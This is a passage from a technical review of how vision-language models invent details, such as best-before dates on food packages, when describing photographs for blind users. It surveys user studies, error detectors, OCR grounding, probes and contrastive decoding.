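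Sighted people can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues recount a case involving Aira, a service that connects blind people with trained sighted agents. An AI description said that a person's hands were on a braille book, and the agent agreed. The user later shared the description with a group and learned that the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. Hearing the description may have influenced what the agent saw, though the account doesn't establish this. Asking "What date do you see?" is safer than asking "Does this say 14 March?" The helper also needs to see the carton itself, in person or on live video, because the photograph may not include the date.

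### How many errors people notice

Interviews overstate how well these checks work, because people can only describe the errors they eventually discovered. Hong and Kacorri measured how many errors people miss. They gave 12 participants each 15 grocery products, including cola, diet cola, crisps and dried herbs, and an app that named the product in a photograph. The participants went through all the products twice and said each time whether they thought the app was right.

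The app was right 76 percent of the time and made about seven mistakes per person. Participants noticed 49 percent of the mistakes on average, although this varied widely between people. They rarely rejected a correct answer. In the second round they decided faster but didn't catch a significantly larger share of the mistakes. Products with the same shape, texture and weight, such as a can of cola and a can of diet cola, were a particular problem.

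This was an older kind of object recogniser trained on these 15 products, so it could confuse two of them but couldn't invent a date. The task was also easier in some ways than everyday life, because the participants knew they were looking for errors and the experimenter had told them which products were in the set. Hong and Kacorri also asked how often participants verified the results of the apps they regularly used. For 9 of the 20 pairings of a person and an app, the participant said they never did. If people miss half the errors about objects they are holding, they may well miss a larger share of errors about dates, which they can't feel.

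In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Huh, Xu and colleagues asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers to questions from VizWiz. The answers came from GPT-4V, Gemini and people with experience in describing images. The blind and low-vision raters found all three sources highly plausible, with an average rating of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted raters who could see the pictures rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than those from the other two sources.

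Those two results aren't directly comparable, because one group judged how likely an answer was to be correct and the other could check whether it was. But Huh and colleagues also had sighted people rate answers without the pictures, and report that blind and low-vision raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did. The reason isn't clear. Sighted people may know better what such photographs usually show, or may be less used to relying on descriptions.

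In follow-up interviews, the blind and low-vision raters said that a lot of detail made an answer seem more correct, while expressions of uncertainty made them trust it less. Neither detail nor uncertainty reliably shows whether an answer is correct. In the test by Garg and colleagues, Molmo invented a box of butter and included a postcode in its description. GPT-4V and the human experts often mentioned uncertainty because the pictures were poor. Gemini did so less often and seldom declined to answer, and the raters trusted its answers even though they were short. An app that reports it can't read a date clearly may therefore seem less trustworthy than one that makes a date up. This may partly explain why participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues reported high trust in an app that often gave them false answers.

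### Showing users where descriptions differ

Chen and colleagues built a tool that compares answers. It sends a photograph and a question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, breaks the nine descriptions into separate facts and combines them into one text that shows the alternatives, such as a table top that is "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)". It also writes a short summary of where the descriptions agree, where they differ and which details appear in only one.

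Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried it on nine deliberately difficult pictures, six of them from VizWiz. They got a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined text and summary for the last three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything that seemed unreliable, including claims that were false, subjective or impossible to confirm from the picture.

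| | One description | List of nine | Combined text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported as unreliable, per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Reports of claims that were false | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Reports of claims that the picture couldn't confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Reports of claims that were sound | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants reported 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined text and summary as with a single description. Their reports were also more often justified (88 percent compared with 78 percent, excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant remarks). Fourteen of the 15 preferred variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Most found the list of nine tiring, because a screen reader reads it from start to finish and the listener has to remember the differences.

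Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many there were to find, so the 4.9 doesn't mean that participants caught five times as large a share of the errors. Lower trust was appropriate for these pictures, which were chosen to make models disagree, but the study can't show whether the tool would also lower trust in a good description of an easy picture.

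Participants relied almost entirely on inconsistency between the descriptions, which was the reason for 112 of the 118 reports they made with the combined text and summary. This helped them notice errors in only some of the descriptions, but it also led one participant to doubt a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Errors that all the descriptions share would be much harder to notice. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about points all the models agreed on.

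Comparing answers from several models should expose invented details better when many values are plausible. If three models each invent a best-before date for a milk carton, they will probably give different dates, and the disagreement will alert the user. If they each invent the strength of a box of paracetamol tablets, they could easily all give 500 mg, because that is the usual strength.

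## How software can detect an invented detail

Chen and colleagues' tool shows listeners where descriptions differ but leaves them to decide what to doubt. Software called a detector can make that decision for them. It takes the model's answer, often with the photograph and the question, and computes a score for how likely the answer is to be right. If the score falls below a threshold, the app can warn the user or withhold the answer. Nearly all published detectors look for wrong answers of any kind, so a 3 misread as an 8 counts the same as a date that was never in the picture. Their results therefore indicate only indirectly how many invented details they would catch.

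Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

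A confidence score can match a model's accuracy and still have a poor AUROC. A model that reports 90 percent confidence in every answer and is right 90 percent of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, found a similar case among small models naming dishes in food photographs. One model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, yet its AUROC was 0.56.

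| Detector | What it uses | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | Almost none | An interface that reports them, as some do |
| Stated confidence | A number the model gives when asked | A few words or one more request | Any public interface |
| Repeated samples | Several answers to the same question | Often 5 to 20 requests | Any public interface |
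| Altered image | The answer's probability with and without the evidence | At least one more run | Token probabilities, or repeated answers |
| Separate OCR | Text that another program finds in the photograph | One OCR run | Any public interface |
| Second model | Another model's verdict or its own answer | One request to that model | Any public interface |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Almost none after training | The model's internals |

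### Two comparisons on invoices

Two studies compare several detectors on text in images, though the images show business documents rather than food packages. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) uses GPT-4o to extract dates, tax numbers and other fields from invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two other models to extract fields from real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The table gives each method's AUROC, with a range where the method was tested on several combinations of model and document collection.

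| Signal | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.550–0.736 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.544–0.728 |
| Classifier using OCR features | 0.896 | – |
| Classifier combining many signals | 0.928 | 0.908–0.996 |

The GPT-4o column covers only 267 fields, of which about 71 were wrong, so small differences in it could be due to chance. The classifiers also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of similar documents. Still, Kumar's combined classifier scored 0.858 on receipts without retraining, well above the scores from the model's own signals on the invoices.

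### Token probabilities

The usual score is the geometric mean of the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens it wrote:

score = exp[(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ]

This average can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. Suppose "The best-before date is 14 March" takes ten tokens, and the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "14" and 0.99 to each of the others. The score is 0.88, which looks safe. Scoring only the date would avoid the problem. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, weighted each token by how relevant it is to the answer. This raised the average AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678 across 18 combinations of model and test.

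Kumar got a much larger gain, from 0.705 to 0.880, by training a classifier on the lowest probability, the spread and similar statistics. Some of that gain may come from the classifier's other inputs, which were the type of field and probabilities from a second prompt.

Ferdous's results are far better. On food photographs degraded by blur, glare or darkness, a seven-billion-parameter model reached an average AUROC of 0.98 from token probabilities, compared with 0.69 from stated confidence. But the model only had to choose among four dishes, and blur may well split its probability between two of them. A missing date need not have that effect if the language prior strongly favours one answer. In the earlier example of the tin, the model's confidence in 2028 was almost as high with no digit in the frame as with a smudged one.

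Shrinking a model to fit a cheap device can also make this signal less reliable. When Ferdous stored a two-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the AUROC of its token probabilities dropped from 0.95 to 0.80.

### Confidence the model states

Any app can ask the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 100, but the ratings are mostly high whether the answer is right or wrong, and they may have little to do with the image.

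In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues tested this mainly on mathematical problems with images. They replaced a model's written description of the image with a different one and checked whether its confidence changed. Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence barely changed in about 40 percent of comparisons. For a version with extra training to make its stated confidence more accurate, confidence barely changed in 82 to 90 percent. Hiding part of the reasoning from the models lowered their confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised it again. If labels work the same way, a model could write that the date is blurred and still report 90 percent confidence in "14 March".

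### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

A detector can ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy does this by meaning instead of wording. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the method, the software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, the formula is

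H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the number of answers in group k divided by the total number of answers. It needs only the answers themselves. Another version, described in *Semantic Energy* (2025), weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, so it also needs token probabilities.

Suppose the date on the milk carton is out of frame and an app asks for it ten times. The model answers 14 March three times, 12 March twice, and five other dates once each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

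H = −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.83

The maximum score for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, which would require ten different dates. 1.83 is high, so the app warns the user.

If the model gives 14 March all ten times because that is a typical date for such milk, there is only one group, with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero. The date is still invented, but the app gives no warning. The same happens if a tin's best-before date is on its base and the model instead reports 2026, the year in the label's copyright line, all ten times.

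It is hard for software to decide which answers mean the same thing. Hoche and colleagues found that a common sentence-comparison model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact. Models that test whether one sentence implies another made the opposite error, giving a score of only 0.29 to pairs such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence with the same answer. When the researchers used a comparison model they had trained themselves, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. On VizWiz, with 20 samples per question, it rose only from 0.644 to 0.675.

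Dates are easier to check, because software can convert "14/03" and "14 MAR" to the same date and compare them exactly. It shouldn't compare them character by character, since "14 March" and "19 March" are different dates but match in seven of eight characters.

Repeated errors are the more serious problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked text-only models factual questions and separated errors that stayed the same in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant ones. It can fall below 0.5 because an error that never varies has zero entropy, while some correct answers vary. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but constant errors were about as common or slightly more common.

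Some models repeat their errors more often than others. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), Darshan and colleagues sampled three answers to each question from four text-only models. When all three answers were wrong, at least two of them agreed 16 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model and test. Jin and colleagues likewise attribute sampling's weak results on documents to models that return the same wrong value every time.

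### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each token with and without the picture. A detector can do the same for a whole answer, using an altered photograph:

D = log p(answer | photograph, question) − log p(answer | altered photograph, question)

A score near zero suggests that the answer came from the language prior. The earlier tin gives a feel for the values.

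| What the photograph shows | Answer | Probability with it | Probability without the digit | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit out of frame | 2028 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Smudged digit | 2028 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Clear 8 | 2028 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Clear 3 | 2023 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.57 |

The score separates the invention from the clear readings, but a correct year scores lower if it was likely anyway than if it was surprising, so a strict threshold would flag many ordinary dates that the model read correctly. The test also misses the copyright year, because that answer does depend on the photograph, but on the wrong part of it.

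Masking smaller regions of the image can reveal which part an answer came from. If covering the copyright line changes the answer and covering the rest of the label doesn't, the model took the year from the copyright line. However, each region requires another run, and the software must first locate the text. Other methods compare the semantic entropy of answers to the original and altered images, though *HEDGE* (2025) warns that scores based on altered images can be poorly calibrated.

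A black image also looks unlike a normal photograph, and models may react to the blackness itself, as in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) instead swaps in a real image for which the same question has a different answer. For the carton, that could be a photograph of another carton with a different legible date. If the model is just as confident in "14 March" after the swap, its confidence doesn't depend on the printed date.

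### Checking against a separate OCR program

A conventional OCR program can search the photograph for the date the model gave. This check is more independent than asking the model again because, as Gardella and colleagues explain, vision-language models combine visual input with linguistic context in a way that conventional OCR doesn't. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which compares detectors for text models, similarly concludes that outside evidence is the most direct check on errors a model repeats with confidence.

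Jin and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC convert both the model's answer and the OCR output to a standard form, then look for the answer in the OCR text. No match is a strong sign of error, and several matches make the answer ambiguous. Their software also measures how sharp and tall the matching text is in the image.

A value can match text on the page and still be wrong. On the real invoices, 48.3 percent of Qwen's values were wrong, but only 14.6 percent of all its values had no match on the page, so at least about 70 percent of the wrong values did have a match. Many of these errors must have been real text assigned to the wrong field. In one case, Gemini gave the time stamp of a printout as the invoice's issue date and stated 94 percent confidence.

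The combined classifier scored that date at 0.08. It also uses the value's position relative to nearby text, and the position of the same field on earlier documents with a similar layout. A detector for package photos could check whether a date is next to the words "best before". Earlier layouts would help less, since packages vary in shape and people photograph them from any angle.

The matching rule also needs care. Jin and colleagues accept two dates as equal if they share at least two numbers. This handles different formats, but it would also treat 14 March 2026 and 14 March 2027 as the same date, so a checker for dates on food would need a stricter rule.

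The main drawback of an OCR check is false alarms on difficult photographs. If the vision-language model reads a faint date that the OCR program misses, the detector will flag a correct answer.

### A second model, or a second prompt

A second model can either judge the first model's answer or answer the question itself. An independent answer is safer, because a judge may accept an invented date that sounds plausible. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which the text model Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating an error, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 percent of cases. The share could be higher for invented dates if the models have similar priors.

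Kumar gets some of the benefit from a single model by using two different prompts. The first requests each field by name, which can lead the model to supply a value even if there is none. The second tells the model to scan the document and list the values it finds. If only the first prompt produces a date, the date is suspect. Adding the second prompt raised the AUROC of Kumar's classifier from 0.911 to 0.928. For a carton, an app could request the best-before date in one prompt and all the visible text in another. Both prompts go to the same model, though, so a strong prior could still produce the same invented date in both answers.

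### Probes on the model's internal activations

As a model processes a photograph, each layer of its network computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these hidden states whether the model's answer is right. It could detect an invented detail because the hidden states may reflect that text in the photograph is illegible even when the answer doesn't.

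In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) built probes to decide when a model should withhold an answer about text in an image. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, and tried probes on hidden states and on attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. They averaged both kinds of values over the answer's tokens.

One design fed the activations from all layers into a single four-layer network. Another averaged the attention to the image and classified the result. The best design overall trained a separate probe on the hidden states of each layer, kept the five probes that performed best on validation data, and took a majority vote.

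Yao and colleagues took their questions from four collections: OCRBench v2, with 10,000 varied reading tasks; SEED-Bench-2-Plus, with about 2,300 questions on charts, maps and web pages; 1,612 images from HierText, which contains documents and text in everyday scenes; and 4,848 EgoTextVQA questions about driving videos. They used 60 percent of each collection for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

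Their main measure is abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. Partly right answers count in proportion. The table shows the average over the four collections for all eight baselines and the two best probes.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.604 | 0.455 |
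| Agreement among five samples | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.427 | 0.504 |
| Model trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Model trained to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | 0.628* | 0.539* |
| Total attention to the image | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| Similarity of answer and image activations | 0.586 | 0.515 |
| Probe on attention to the image | 0.721 | 0.737* |
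| Probes on hidden states, majority vote | 0.750 | 0.727 |

*Without the videos.

Yao and colleagues report a gain of 7.6 percent over the best baseline, but the hidden-state probes beat each model's best baseline by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. Most of that gain came from the videos. On the three collections of still images, the probes averaged 0.754 for Qwen, compared with 0.751 for the trained judge, and 0.753 for Gemma, compared with 0.750 for repeated sampling. Those baselines beat the probes on HierText, which is probably the closest of the four collections to photographs of packages. The probes do have a practical advantage, because they need only one run and performed well on both models, whereas the best baseline differed between the models.

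The researchers also used altered examples to test probes trained on HierText. They covered text with white boxes, added noise, changed questions to ask about text that didn't exist, or put a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the answer. Average abstention accuracy was 0.825. This is encouraging because the changed questions resemble a request for a date that is out of frame. But if most of the altered questions had no readable answer, a probe that abstained too readily would also score well.

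Probes transferred less well between collections. Qwen's hidden-state probes scored 0.763 on SEED-Bench-2-Plus after training on it, but averaged 0.537 on the other three collections. Probes trained on the more varied OCRBench v2 averaged 0.668 on the collections left out of their training. An app for food labels would need training photographs that include blurred, badly framed and undated packages.

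Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, used the comparison with a black image to train a probe. For questions that the model answered correctly, they penalised the probe unless its confidence score was higher with the real image than with a black one. Across five models, the probe's average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a similar probe trained without this penalty and 0.656 for asking the model about its confidence. Once trained, the probe needs only the real photograph and gives its score before the model starts its answer, so an app could immediately ask for a better picture.

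Probes are also less accurate on errors that a model repeats. In the study by Tan and colleagues, probes trained on a different set of questions had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on constant errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 on varying errors. They still did much better than semantic entropy on the constant errors, and adding a probe on a second model that had read the same answer raised the range to 0.79 to 0.88.

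*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, so that detection doesn't require sampling several answers. Like semantic entropy itself, such a probe would probably miss an invented detail that the model repeats in every sample, because its training target in that case is zero.

The company that runs a closed model could train these probes, but developers who use the model through its public interface can't, because the interface doesn't expose hidden states.

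### False alarms when inventions are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common inventions are, but the value of a warning does. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of invented dates and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same width, its AUROC is about 0.97, higher than Jin and colleagues achieved on real invoices. The share of warnings that are justified is

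r × t / [r × t + (1 − r) × f]

where r is the share of dates that are invented, t the share of inventions caught and f the share of sound dates flagged.

| Out of 1,000 dates | 2 percent invented | 30 percent invented |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions caught | 18 of 20 | 270 of 300 |
| Sound dates flagged | 98 of 980 | 70 of 700 |
| Warnings that are justified | 16 percent | 79 percent |

When inventions are rare, five out of six warnings are false, and users may start to ignore them. A stricter threshold gives fewer false warnings but misses more inventions. With the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 1 percent of sound dates catches about 59 percent of invented ones. If 20 out of 1,000 dates are invented, this threshold gives about 12 correct warnings and 10 false ones, and 8 invented dates reach the user without a warning.

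Jin and colleagues set their threshold so that at most 10 percent of the accepted fields would be wrong. They could then accept no more than 7 percent of fields using stated confidence or repeated sampling. The combined classifier, which chose between the two models' answers, accepted 49 to 72 percent. A 10 percent error rate would still be far too high for medicine doses.

The threshold must also work on photographs worse than the ones used to set it. Ferdous set each model's threshold so that the model answered 90 percent of questions about clean photographs, then applied the same thresholds to photographs with severe glare. The seven-billion-parameter model answered 44 percent of those questions, all correctly. The compressed two-billion-parameter model answered 65 percent, and 18 percent of its answers were wrong.

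## Tying the answer to what is visible in the image

A detector works only after a model has written a date. Grounding methods act earlier, making the answer depend more on the photograph. The most direct method splits the question about the carton into steps and leaves as few of them as possible to the language model.

Suppose the top fold of the carton is in the frame this time. It reads "BEST BEFORE 14 MAR" and, on the next line, "L040326", the lot number that the dairy uses to trace a batch. An app could process the photograph like this:

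| Step | Error it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the regions that may contain a date | Giving a date when the photograph shows none | It misses a faint date or picks the lot number |
| Cut them out of the original photograph and enlarge them | Misreadings caused by shrinking the whole picture | The cut removes a digit or the words "best before" |
| Read the characters, leaving gaps for illegible ones | Putting a plausible digit in place of a smear | The software fills the gap anyway or confuses similar shapes |
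| Return the characters with their location | Giving a date that has no source on the package | The location is correct but belongs to other text |
| Interpret the characters as a date | Turning "10/01" into a month the user can't question | The order of day and month stays unclear |

Searching for a region does the most to prevent invented details, because the app can stop if it finds nothing that looks like a date. The search doesn't help if the app finds the wrong text. If it picks the lot number and drops the L, "040326" becomes 4 March 2026, and someone who asks on 8 March will throw away good milk. Every digit in that answer is on the carton, in the place the app reports. To avoid this, the app has to check which words are printed next to the number, as the OCBC team's detector did for invoices.

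The app should crop the region from the original photograph. In the earlier example, the date was 10 pixels tall at full size but 5.5 pixels tall in the copy that Claude received. A small crop from the original wouldn't need shrinking, so the date would stay 10 pixels tall. Enlarging it to 30 pixels spreads it over more of the squares that the vision encoder processes, but adds no detail, so it won't sharpen a smeared digit.

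The location should come from the software that found the region, because a language model that writes the location as part of its answer can invent that too. Interpretation comes last so that the app can read out the original characters along with the date, as in "10/01, probably 10 January", and the user can object if the date seems wrong.

More steps also mean more chances to fail. If finding the right region, cropping it and reading it each worked 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three would work for about 86 percent of photographs. Choosing the wrong region is much worse than missing the region, because it leads to a false date rather than a needless refusal.

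Some vision-language models now do the cropping themselves. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate a photograph while answering. This should help with small print for the same reason that cropping helps in the pipeline. But the model controls where it looks and when it stops, and nothing forces it to decline to answer after zooming in on an empty fold.

### Software built to read dates

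Food companies wanted date-reading software before vision-language models existed, because a wrong or illegible use-by date can force a product recall. In a factory, the checking system already has the correct date and only has to compare it with the print, whereas an app in someone's kitchen has no correct date to compare against.

In *Deep Bayesian Self-Training*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Calivá and colleagues (2018) sorted three sets of photographs from a large food company before trying to read any dates. They used four categories: photographs with a day and month, with only one of the two, with no date, and too poor to read. In one set of 1,404 photographs, 375 showed no date and 315 were unreadable, so nearly half could not have supported an answer.

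They then trained neural networks to make some of these distinctions. The networks correctly separated photographs with any kind of date from those without one 88.1 to 96.2 percent of the time, depending on the set, and complete dates from unreadable ones 90.1 percent of the time. Suppose a similar filter were right about 95 percent of both the answerable and the unanswerable photographs in the earlier test of 200 packages. Model A, which always gave a date, would then invent 4 dates instead of 80, but could no longer answer 6 of the 120 answerable questions.

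The filter would probably do much worse on unfamiliar photographs. A network that was 95.9 percent accurate at recognising complete dates in one set was only 63.8 percent accurate on another, which came from different cameras, photographers and sites. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues raised the lower figure to 76.4 percent by comparing the network's internal activations with typical examples from both sets. Photographs by blind users differ even more from factory pictures.

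Later systems also read the dates. Zidane and Soliman (2023) review several of them in *Ladder Bottom-up Convolutional Bidirectional Variational Autoencoder for Image Translation*. Seker and Ahn's system finds the date on the package, locates the day, month and year within it, and then reads the characters. Rebedea and Florea's system reads the text first and then applies rules for valid date formats. Such rules would reject 30 February, but they would accept the lot number "040326" because it could also be a date.

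Zidane and Soliman's own software reads Arabic dates printed in the separate dots that many industrial printers produce. One network turns the dotted digits into solid ones, and a second reads them. The researchers trained the first network on 60,000 generated images of unrealistic dates, such as 9999/99/9, so that it would learn the digits' shapes in any position. This should also keep it from learning which dates are common and guessing from that, as a vision-language model does. However, they trained the second network on dates from 2019 to 2027. The conversion was 97 percent accurate on 3,000 images of realistic dates, but these were also generated, and the researchers did not vary the lighting or rotation.

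Newer assistants often skip the separate steps. *Naviblind* (Tran, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that sends the whole photograph and a spoken Vietnamese question to Gemini 2.0 Flash and instructs the model to report when it can't determine a detail. The model got 77.8 percent of the answers right in a test on 225 product pictures. But the test counted an answer as correct if software rated its meaning at least 0.7 similar to the reference answer, and a sentence with one wrong digit in the date could easily pass. In addition, two-thirds of the pictures were mirror images, which are a poor substitute for the photographs that blind people take.

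### Contrastive decoding

Cropping changes the image that the model receives. Contrastive decoding instead changes how the model chooses each token. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Visual contrastive decoding computes these scores once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, then combines them:

contrastive score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the distorted image

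The number α sets the strength of the correction, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They distorted images with random noise and mostly set α to 1. The idea is that distortion makes a model rely more on its language prior, so its output for the distorted copy shows what to subtract. As they added noise to a photograph of a black banana, for example, "black" became less likely and the model favoured "yellow" and "green".

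In this version of the earlier example of the tin with the smudged last digit, the only candidates are 3 and 8. The prior still favours the 8 by three to one, but the smudge fits a 3 twice as well as an 8. If the digit is completely invisible in the distorted copy, the scores with α = 1 are as follows.

| Digit | Score with real image | Score with distorted image | Contrastive score | Probability before | Probability after |
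|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 40% | 57% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 60% | 43% |

The model now writes 2023 instead of 2028. This is an improvement if the tin reads 2023, but if the last digit is a smudged 8 that looks like a 3, the correction made a right answer wrong.

If the digit is out of frame, the real and distorted images give the same scores, 0 for the 3 and 1.1 for the 8. The formula returns those scores unchanged, so the model still writes 2028, with a probability of 75 percent. In terms of Bayes' rule, the contrastive probability of each digit is proportional to

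prior × likelihood^(1 + α)

The method counts the evidence more than once without reducing the weight of the prior. It can therefore correct some misreadings, but it has nothing to amplify when the photograph contains no evidence, which is when models invent dates. Even for the smudge in the original example, which fitted a 3 only slightly better than an 8, α would have to be about 4 before the model wrote 2023.

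Real distortions are also messier than this calculation suggests. Subtracting scores can make nonsensical tokens more likely, so Leng and colleagues only allow tokens whose original probability is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. But if a model gives the wrong digit a probability of 95 percent and the right one 4 percent, this rule removes the right one before the contrast can help it.

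Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects, but later work casts doubt on what such gains mean. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) attributes much of the improvement on POPE to crude shifts of the model's answers in one direction. In a test reported in *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), visual contrastive decoding mostly made a model more likely to answer "yes". The model correctly confirmed 76.6 percent of present objects, up from 74.4 percent, but it also wrongly confirmed 10.4 percent of absent objects, up from 8.1 percent, and overall accuracy stayed at 83.1 percent.

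Chen, Li and colleagues also found that, in image descriptions, the rule that removes unlikely tokens reduced invented objects by itself, so some of the improvement comes from that rule rather than the contrast. All five contrastive methods they tested made descriptions wordier, with more adjectives and numbers. In a separate experiment, giving the model a more detailed opening to continue raised the share of descriptions with an invented object from 20 to 32 percent, though the share of mentioned objects that were invented barely changed.

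They also state that the method favours the right token over a wrong one only if the distortion lowers the right token's score by more. Noise spread over a whole carton may not lower the correct date's score more than a wrong date's. *Beyond Blind Noising*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, shows that noise destroys useful visual information as well as triggering hallucinations, so the subtraction can remove real content along with invented content.

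More recent methods therefore select what to distort. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) removes the most prominent object regardless of the question, and on a carton that object might well be the brand name. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) first locates the evidence relevant to the question and builds the distorted image from that. This should work better for dates, provided that the model finds the right part of the image.

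The effect can reverse between languages. Karamolegkou and colleagues, whose altered-text tests in Greek and Arabic are described earlier, also applied contrastive methods to scans of real books. One method, M3ID, compares the model's predictions with and without the image.

| Change in character error rate, in percentage points | Visual contrastive decoding | M3ID |
|---|---|---|
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −1.06 |
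| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −1.73 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | −2.95 | +7.76 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.50 | +2.91 |

Negative numbers are improvements. M3ID helped both models in Greek and hurt both in Arabic, while visual contrastive decoding helped in Arabic and had no significant effect in Greek. A setting that works on English labels may not work on labels in other languages.

Restricting the output is riskier still. When the researchers restricted the two models to tokens that fit the Greek script, the error rate rose by 62 to 75 points. An app that allowed only well-formed dates would have a different problem, because the model could not report a missing date.

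### A version for photographs by blind users

Pan, Shi and Gao (2026), in *Multi-Perspective Visual Contrastive Decoding for Reliable Assistance*, adapted contrastive decoding to three common problems in blind users' photographs. For blur and bad lighting, their system contrasts the photograph with a noisy copy, as Leng and colleagues did. For objects partly out of frame, it retrieves similar pictures from a stored collection for context. For objects too near or too far away, it uses a separate detector to find them and crops the photograph around them. The system then weights the three results by confidence.

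On captions for VizWiz photographs, the method raised the CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, from 0.874 to 0.935. The gain was much larger on WHOOPS, a collection of pictures that defy common sense, where the score rose from 0.906 to 1.300. Contrast should help most on pictures like these because, like the black banana, they contain clear evidence that contradicts the prior.

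Cropping contributed the most on the VizWiz photographs. Removing it lowered the CIDEr score by 0.048, compared with 0.032 for removing the retrieved pictures and 0.021 for removing the noise. This supports finding and enlarging the relevant region before trying anything more elaborate. The retrieved pictures could lead to wrong dates, since photographs of similar cartons may help identify the milk but show other cartons' dates.

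The full system took 7.3 seconds per photograph, compared with 2.9 for the model it builds on. Pan and colleagues did not test it with blind users. Caption scores are also a poor measure of whether dates are correct, because a caption with one wrong digit still matches nearly all of the reference wording.

### Training a model to leave gaps

Contrastive decoding leaves the model unchanged. In a June 2025 paper, He and colleagues instead trained a model to handle damaged text by writing the characters a person could make out and leaving a gap for the rest. The paper also introduced a test, KIE-HVQA.

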